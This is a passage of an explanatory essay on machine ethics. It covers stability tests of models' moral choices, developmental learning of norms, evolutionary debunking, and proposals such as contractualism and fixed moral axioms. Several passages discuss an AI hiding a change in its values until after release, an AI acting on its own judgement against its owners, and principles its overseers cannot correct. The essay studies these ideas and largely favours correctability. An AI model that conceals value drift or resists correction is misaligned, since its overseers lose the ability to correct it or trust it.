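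Running each wording many times makes it possible to separate the effect of wording from chance. Suppose a model is run 100 times on each of five wordings of the same case, and it intervenes in 58%, 62%, 55%, 66% and 59% of runs. The variance of these rates is 0.00175, less than the 0.0024 expected from chance alone, so wording has no measurable effect. If the rates were 90%, 90%, 10%, 90% and 20%, the average would still be 60%, but the variance would be 0.17, and the model's decision would depend almost entirely on how the leak was described.

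None of the nine models met the conditions in all three jobs. In the worst case, rewording changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points, and success in one job didn't predict success in another. This is strong evidence against trusting a model because it behaved well in a single test. Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to such agents. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from three scenarios, which they designed so that reasonable people could choose either way. A person might be swayed by wording in a hard case and still reliably refuse to commit robbery.

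A program with no moral understanding could also easily meet all four conditions by waiting for an authority's explicit permission before it acted. Libert and colleagues accept that the conditions are a minimum. They deliberately avoid any comparison with people, so a machine would not reproduce human judgement just by meeting the conditions.

### Learning the way people do

Two models can reach the same verdicts by different routes. A child might hear four scoldings for breaking toys and none for letting them break. The comparison below uses the figures from the earlier examples to show how two learners would develop in that child's position: a rule learner of the kind Nichols describes, which chooses between the narrow and wide rules, and a model-free reward learner.

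| Scoldings for breaking toys | Rule learner: probability that letting a toy break is wrong | Reward learner: value of breaking a toy | Reward learner: value of letting a toy break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −7.6 | 0 |

By the end, both learners treat breaking a toy as wrong and letting one break as barely wrong, so an experimenter who tested them only then couldn't tell them apart. Their early mistakes differ, though. At first the rule learner treats it as possible that a child who only watched did something wrong, while the reward learner treats nothing as wrong. After one scolding for letting a toy break, the rule learner would immediately rate this as certainly wrong, while the reward learner's value for it would fall only to −3.0.

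A developmental standard requires a model to learn from roughly the evidence children get, acquire distinctions in roughly the same order, and make similar mistakes on the way. For example, younger children ignore group size when they generalise a rule, and even older ones tend to treat what is usual as required. A model that generalised like an adult from the start, or never confused the usual with the required, would fail as an account of how children learn, even if all its final moral judgements were right.

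Current language models fail the requirement about evidence, but researchers could still check the order in which a model learns. They could save copies of the network during training and ask each copy the questions psychologists ask children of different ages. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* used a test based on Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, with two dilemmas and twelve statements about each. On its own, such a test may show which stage a model's answers resemble, but not whether the model passed through the earlier ones.

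The last of Cheung's experiments comes closer, because it compared versions of one model with different training. The version of Llama 3.1 tuned as a chatbot showed the strong biases towards inaction and "no". The version that had only learned to predict text didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on about 10 million answers from psychology experiments. The chatbot's preference for inaction therefore probably came from the tuning meant to make it a well-behaved assistant. People's omission bias can't have come from such tuning, so even a model whose bias matched theirs exactly could have acquired it for a different reason.

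Learning moral norms the way humans do matters most for explaining human moral judgement. An engineer doesn't need a machine to learn this way, although one that learned as children do might also fail in more familiar ways. The table shows how each standard is useful for these two aims.

| Standard | A machine fails if | Scientific aim: explaining human judgement | Engineering aim: judging well |
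|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdicts | Its ratings are far from people's, even if they correlate | Necessary, but many theories can pass | Useful where people's verdicts are sound |
| Same spread of opinion | It gives one answer where people split | Necessary for a model of a population | Useful for advice on disputed questions |
| Same distinctions and mistakes | It misses or exaggerates them, or adds its own | Good evidence about how people judge | Useful for the distinctions; copying the mistakes needs a separate argument |
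| Stability | Irrelevant details change its verdict | Only as far as people are stable | Essential |
| Moral Turing test | Judges can tell its answers from a person's | Weak evidence, since style affects the result | Little use, since better answers can give a machine away |
| Right reasons | It overlooks a relevant change in an unfamiliar case | Necessary, if the reasons are the ones people use | Essential |
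| Human route | It needs different evidence, or learns in a different order | The most demanding test of a theory of learning | Optional |

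## Whether human moral judgement is the right target

A machine could learn moral norms as children do and match people's verdicts, but still be wrong whenever people are wrong. *Computational ethics*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, distinguishes descriptive ethics, the study of the moral beliefs people hold, from normative ethics, the study of what is right and wrong. Models of moral learning belong to descriptive ethics, so using one to guide a machine requires further argument.

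### From "people think so" to "it is so"

In the earlier example of the town that favours relatives when handing out jobs, even a perfect model could not show that the practice is right. That conclusion requires the further premise that whatever the town approves of is right, which is a moral claim that no survey can establish. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in 1740, when he complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step.

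Facts can change what a moral premise requires. If causing needless pain is wrong, discovering that fish feel pain changes how people should treat fish. *On the Naturalistic Fallacy* accepts that values cannot be derived from facts alone, but argues that research into where values come from may still be crucial to deciding which are valid. *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?* (2006) challenges the belief that facts and values belong to separate realms, and notes that this belief has led moral philosophers to neglect the empirical sciences.

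The gap causes practical problems when experts and the public disagree. A German commission, established in 2016 to set ethical principles for self-driving cars, prohibited choosing between victims by age. But Awad and colleagues point out that the public is typically willing to spare the young over the old. Kim and colleagues' model of the Moral Machine data includes a weight for being young, so a car that followed it could break the commission's rule. A manufacturer could use more data to measure exactly how far the public disagrees with the commission, but not to decide which of them to follow.

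### A learner that is lucky in its teachers

*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) describes the problem as one of luck. A machine that learns all its norms from people will have true moral beliefs only if those people happened to teach it true ones. Olson's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it and soon began posting abuse, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

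A Bayesian learner raised in a society that accepts slavery might start with two candidate rules, that helping a runaway is wrong and that returning one is wrong, and consider them equally likely. If it assumes that three in four of the verdicts it hears will fit the correct rule, each verdict triples the odds in favour of the rule it fits. If eight neighbours then condemn a woman who hid a runaway and two condemn the man who hunted him down, the learner ends up with odds of 3⁸/3², or 729 to 1, that helping a runaway is wrong.

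In a neighbouring country where opinion divides the other way, the same learner would reach the same odds that returning a runaway is wrong, and its reasoning would be equally good. In the slave society, the two neighbours who condemned the hunter were right, but the learner treats their verdicts as noise.

Other kinds of learner have the same weakness. Kleiman-Weiner's learner would give enslaved people's welfare a weight of zero if everyone it cared about did, unless it grew attached to an enslaved person. A reward learner would get approval for returning runaways and a scolding for hiding them.

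The moral norms people learn also depend on who happens to teach them, and many who grew up with slavery accepted it. This human weakness doesn't excuse the same weakness in machines, and it is a reason to doubt that matching the people around them is a good enough aim for machines.

### The evolutionary debunking argument

Even the best teachers might be mistaken if evolution gave the whole species mistaken values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this worry with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab is native to Australia. But you have lost your justification for it, because the pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was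 true.

Applied to morals, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced people's moral values.
2. Selection favoured values that helped people survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were true.
3. People who learn that a belief came from a process that doesn't track the truth, and who have no independent support for it, are not justified in holding it.
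4. So people's moral values are unjustified.

Dale's model of innate biases would support the first premise. If Heyes is right that children build their thinking about norms largely from what they hear, genes have had less direct influence on that thinking. But an argument of the same form can work without a claim about genes. If children learn the doing/allowing distinction from a biased sample of scoldings, they will learn it whether or not it matters morally.

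Some debunking arguments target only certain values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence. François Jaquet argues that it undermines people's preference for their own species. Other debunking arguments target all moral values. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street posed a dilemma for realists, who think that some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes. If natural selection had nothing to do with truths about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have led people to them. Realists could reply that selection favoured ancestors who grasped these truths, but Street considers this scientifically unacceptable. She gives up realism and holds that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes.

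### What debunking does to alignment

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on an appropriate set of values. If all human values were hopelessly mistaken, engineers would have nothing to align a machine with. Telling it to follow whichever moral theory is true wouldn't solve the problem, because choosing that instruction also requires a value judgement. Dale and Saad regard arguments that all human values are mistaken as the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once. But even an unsound argument can affect what engineers should do if it lowers their confidence in a value, because they then have to decide how to act under that uncertainty.

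More limited debunking arguments can change the details of a target. Suppose an AI follows the result of a vote, and the voters have excluded a group because of an evolved hostility to outsiders. Debunking that hostility gives the voters a reason to include the group. An AI that follows people's preferences instead may still need to consider such arguments, because people might prefer it to take the origins of their values into account.

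Rejecting moral realism only partly protects moral beliefs from challenges based on their evolutionary origins. Suppose an antirealist holds that an act is wrong if people would condemn it after full reflection. If people would stop believing that wasting food is always wrong once they learned how that belief evolved, then the belief is mistaken by the antirealist's own standard.

A machine might also encounter debunking arguments. If its training included none, it might change its values the first time it read one. Engineers could try to remove the premises of these arguments from its data, but the premises are scattered across biology and philosophy, and a capable machine could work them out again. Engineers could instead train it to accept good debunking arguments, such as the claim that favouring one's own species comes from tribal feeling. The machine might then generalise too far and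 conclude that friends and family don't matter either. It might also conceal the change until after its release, as a child with a strict religious upbringing may wait until she leaves home to explore her doubts.

Dale and Saad conclude that a machine should err towards changing its values too little, because responding badly to debunking could make a safe machine dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous one safe. They suggest a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which acts only when most or all members agree and whose mistakes people can correct. To test it, they would fabricate evidence that the badness of premature death is an evolutionary illusion, then have the members vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The members wouldn't know that the victim was hypothetical.

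The protection this gives depends on how different the members are. If a bad argument sways each of three members 10% of the time, it will sway all three once in 1,000 times if they fail independently, but once in ten if they always fail together. Dale and Saad's illustration uses three copies of GPT-4 with different fine-tuning, which may not make them independent enough. A parliament that does nothing when its members disagree is also poorly suited to tasks where inaction can be dangerous, such as driving on a motorway.

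### Evolved values as the definition

One answer to these worries is that there is nothing else to aim at. A 2026 proposal defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that evolution gave people, including their sense of fairness. Researchers and AI systems could then study these values through evolutionary psychology. On this view, an AI is a tool, like a beaver's dam, and its makers should design it to serve people. Shared moral intuitions leave many choices open, but they clearly rule out an AI killing everyone. Debunking arguments have little force here, because the proposal doesn't depend on human values tracking some further truth.

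AI systems may already have absorbed many of these values. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes evolved preferences as substitutes for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks language models have no such drives of their own but pick up human values from text, so the main challenge is to ensure that they apply those values intelligently. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that developers also instil values through written principles and human feedback. It treats the human moral sense as psychologically real, whether or not it tracks anything else. A debunker would agree that this sense is real but dispute its reliability.

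The definition becomes less clear when people reject their own evolved preferences. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat that now makes many of them ill. The proposal deals with this by using what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. This is sensible, but it changes the standard, which was what people evolved to want. Slavery raises the same difficulty, because people with much the same evolved minds kept slaves and later abolished slavery, and we can't tell from facts about those minds which of them were right.

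### Making principles and judgements agree

Awad and colleagues make reflection part of the method. Philosophers use reflective equilibrium to bring general principles and judgements about particular cases into agreement, by revising one or the other when they conflict. Awad and colleagues propose a computational version:

1. Researchers express moral principles as logic, formulas or code.
2. They measure what representative samples of experts and the public think about particular cases.
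3. They compare the principles with these judgements on test cases, from toy examples to real decisions.
4. When the two conflict, people decide together which to change, and the process starts again.

One of their examples is the allocation of donated kidneys. The first principle might be to arrange as many transplants as possible, using public opinion to break ties. If the resulting program favours patients in better general health, tests might show that it disadvantages poor patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses. The researchers would then revise the program and test it again.

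Awad and colleagues also consider programming machines with the judgements people would make if they were well informed and unbiased. Most people don't know how much pain and inconvenience dialysis involves, and finding out might change whom they would prioritise. Researchers can also ask the public which features should count, such as urgency, and which should not, such as race, and adjust the program accordingly.

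Reflective equilibrium could expose some of the errors of a slave society. Americans who declared that all men are created equal while keeping slaves had inconsistent beliefs. But consistency doesn't determine which belief to give up, and some defenders of slavery resolved the inconsistency by denying that the declaration applied to everyone. The method works best when people start with reasonably good judgements, and when the people a principle harms help revise it.

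### What the people affected would agree to

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that machines should aim for what the people affected by a decision would agree to. Ideally, everyone would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. One way to score an agreement x is to multiply together what each person gains from it:

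Π Δuᵢ(x)

Here Δuᵢ(x) is person i's gain compared with no cooperation. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero.

Negotiating everything would take far too long, so people use cheaper methods. They follow rules, imagine what others would accept, or ask what would happen if everybody did the same. A machine should choose the method m that maximises

E[Π Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)]

where E is the expected value, xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, and C is the cost of using it. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. The table adds made-up numbers for two people, a host and a neighbour.

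| Occasion and method | Result | Gains | Product | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night, follow the rule | Quiet at 10 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary night, imagine a negotiation | Quiet at 10 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| New Year's Eve, follow the rule | Quiet at 10 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| New Year's Eve, imagine a negotiation | Neighbour comes to a late party | 5 and 3 | 15 | 3 | 12 |

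On an ordinary night, following the rule gives the same result as working out what the neighbour would accept and takes less effort, but on New Year's Eve the extra effort is worthwhile. On this view, rules store the results of earlier agreements, so a machine that understands what a rule is for can recognise a justified exception.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 dilemmas that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In half of them, everyone would benefit if the agent broke a common rule. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did poorly on these cases. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computation, and models that chose between the two methods fell in between. Because the researchers had set the correct answers by working out the contractualist solution, the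 results show that models can apply the method, but not that its answers are morally right.

Contractualists have a good reply to debunking. If morality consists of arrangements that benefit everyone, and evolution favoured people who could find such arrangements, then evolution pushed moral judgement in the right direction. This won't persuade someone who thinks that morality is more than mutual benefit.

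Contractualism also condemns slavery whatever the learner's teachers think, because enslaved people would not freely agree to it. But the formula measures gains from a baseline. If the baseline is life under constant threat of violence, a single day of rest counts as a gain, so a slaveholder's offer could get a positive score. Levine and colleagues exclude such bargains by requiring agreements to be free from coercion, a moral principle that doesn't come from the bargaining itself.

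### Principles that no teacher can change

Olson's solution is to give norm learners a few fixed moral principles that training can't override. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built a learner with five such principles. Four prohibit harming an agent, hindering someone's freedom, treating people unfairly, and hindering access to resources. The fifth requires helping others.

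When asked about kicking a dog, the program searches for a chain of facts that connects the act to one of these principles. Its background knowledge includes that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it. Since harming an agent is forbidden, the program concludes that kicking a dog is too, however often people tell it otherwise. If it finds no such chain, as with slurping soup from the bowl, it accepts what it has learned from others.

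Olson and Forbus tested this in an "Inverted World", using 133 descriptions of violations from studies of how people distinguish morality from convention. They reversed the verdicts, so that hitting people and eating with one's fingers both became obligatory. The learner with fixed principles could still judge moral cases correctly, but adopted the inverted conventions. Three- and four-year-olds treat hitting much as this learner did. The test favoured the program somewhat, because where earlier studies disagreed about whether a rule was moral, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their principles.

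The principle about freedom should rule out slavery in any society, but to apply it the program has to recognise enslaved people as agents, just as it recognised the dog. A society that denies their humanity could corrupt this background knowledge as well as the rules. An unconditional ban on harm also seems to forbid surgery and self-defence unless someone defines "harm" to exclude them, and that definition would then contain much of the moral judgement.

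Olson takes seriously the question of who chooses the principles. A machine that accepts them because its engineers wrote them still relies on authority, much like a person who thinks murder is wrong only because God forbids it. Olson answers that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook, but agrees that researchers should look for a more autonomous foundation. For now, guard rails shift some of a machine's dependence on luck from its later teachers to its engineers.

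### Copying human limits

*Bounded Morality* gives a different reason not to copy human verdicts: people have limited time and attention. Kanwal and colleagues describe a moral problem as a network of individuals who affect each other. Breadth is the number of individuals or groups an agent distinguishes, plus the number of links between them. Depth is how many steps ahead the agent considers. Moral regret is the true value of the best action minus the true value of the action the agent chooses.

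In their example, a social network has two extremists, two moderates, and a connector linked to all four. Its moderators can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctioning the connector quickly stops extreme views from spreading, but it also causes resentment that slowly reaches everyone. An agent that looks two steps ahead values the harsher option at −0.088 and the milder one at −0.297, so it sanctions the connector. In the long run, the harsher option is worth −0.955 and the milder one −0.634, so the agent's regret is about 0.32.

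More breadth leaves less capacity for depth. Suppose that considering a network of breadth b for H steps uses b(1 + H) units of capacity, and the agent has 55 units. The researchers' equations then give the following results.

| What the agent distinguishes | Breadth | Steps it can afford | Whom it sanctions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five people | 5 + 6 = 11 | 4 | Extremists and connector | 0.32 |
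| Extremists, connector, moderates | 3 + 2 = 5 | 10 | Extremists only | 0 |
| Moderates and everyone else | 2 + 1 = 3 | 17 | Extremists and connector | 0.32 |

The agent that tracks every person can't look far enough ahead to see the resentment. The agent with two groups looks further ahead than it needs to, but it has to treat the connector and the extremists alike. Only the agent with three groups finds the best option.

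If people often judge like the first or third agent, a machine that learns from their verdicts will copy their mistakes, even when it has the resources to think further. Kanwal and colleagues therefore recommend machines whose moral reasoning expands with their resources. They also suggest that people with the same values can disagree because they divide their attention differently, some considering more people and others thinking further ahead.

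All of this assumes a fixed moral objective. In the example, the agent knows exactly how to value every outcome, and its only difficulty is working out which action is best. If the slave society's measure of welfare left out enslaved people, an agent could look infinitely far ahead, reach zero regret, and still return every runaway. Kanwal and colleagues explicitly avoid arguing for any particular values, so their proposal can correct limited thinking but not a bad objective.

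### Where the views part

These proposals differ on what could make a moral judgement mistaken, and on when a machine should depart from what people taught it.

| Proposal | A judgement is mistaken if | A machine should depart from its teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved values | It conflicts with values people share, or would keep after reflection | When people would want it to on reflection |
| Reflective equilibrium | It doesn't fit with other judgements, principles and facts | After people have revised the principles |
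| Contractualism | Those affected would not agree to it | When they would accept an exception |
| Guard rails | It violates a fixed principle | Whenever their teaching conflicts with a principle |
| Bounded Morality | It falls short of a fixed objective | When thinking further would reduce regret |

Only moral realists need a standard that is independent of all human attitudes. The evolutionary proposal does without one. Contractualists and people who use reflective equilibrium can too, because they can criticise current opinion by appealing to what people would accept under better conditions. Olson speaks of principles that transcend convention, but also describes them as ones that humans collectively agree on. In practice, the disagreement is often about how far to idealise human judgement and who gets to take part.

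Whether a machine should act on its disagreements with people is a separate question. Someone could be certain that moral truths exist and still want machines to defer to people, because people can't easily tell moral insight from a malfunction. Suppose acting on a correct disagreement does 1 unit of good and acting on a mistaken one does 10 units of harm. The machine should then act on its own judgement only if it is right more than about 91% of the time. This is why Dale and Saad want machines that change their values reluctantly and let people correct them.

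In the slave society, slaveholders would be correcting the machine. It could refuse to hunt a runaway and explain its refusal to them, without going as far as hiding him. But if they could correct it, they could retrain it to hunt him. Preventing this would mean giving the machine at least one principle that its owners can't change, and if its engineers chose the wrong principle, nobody could correct that either.
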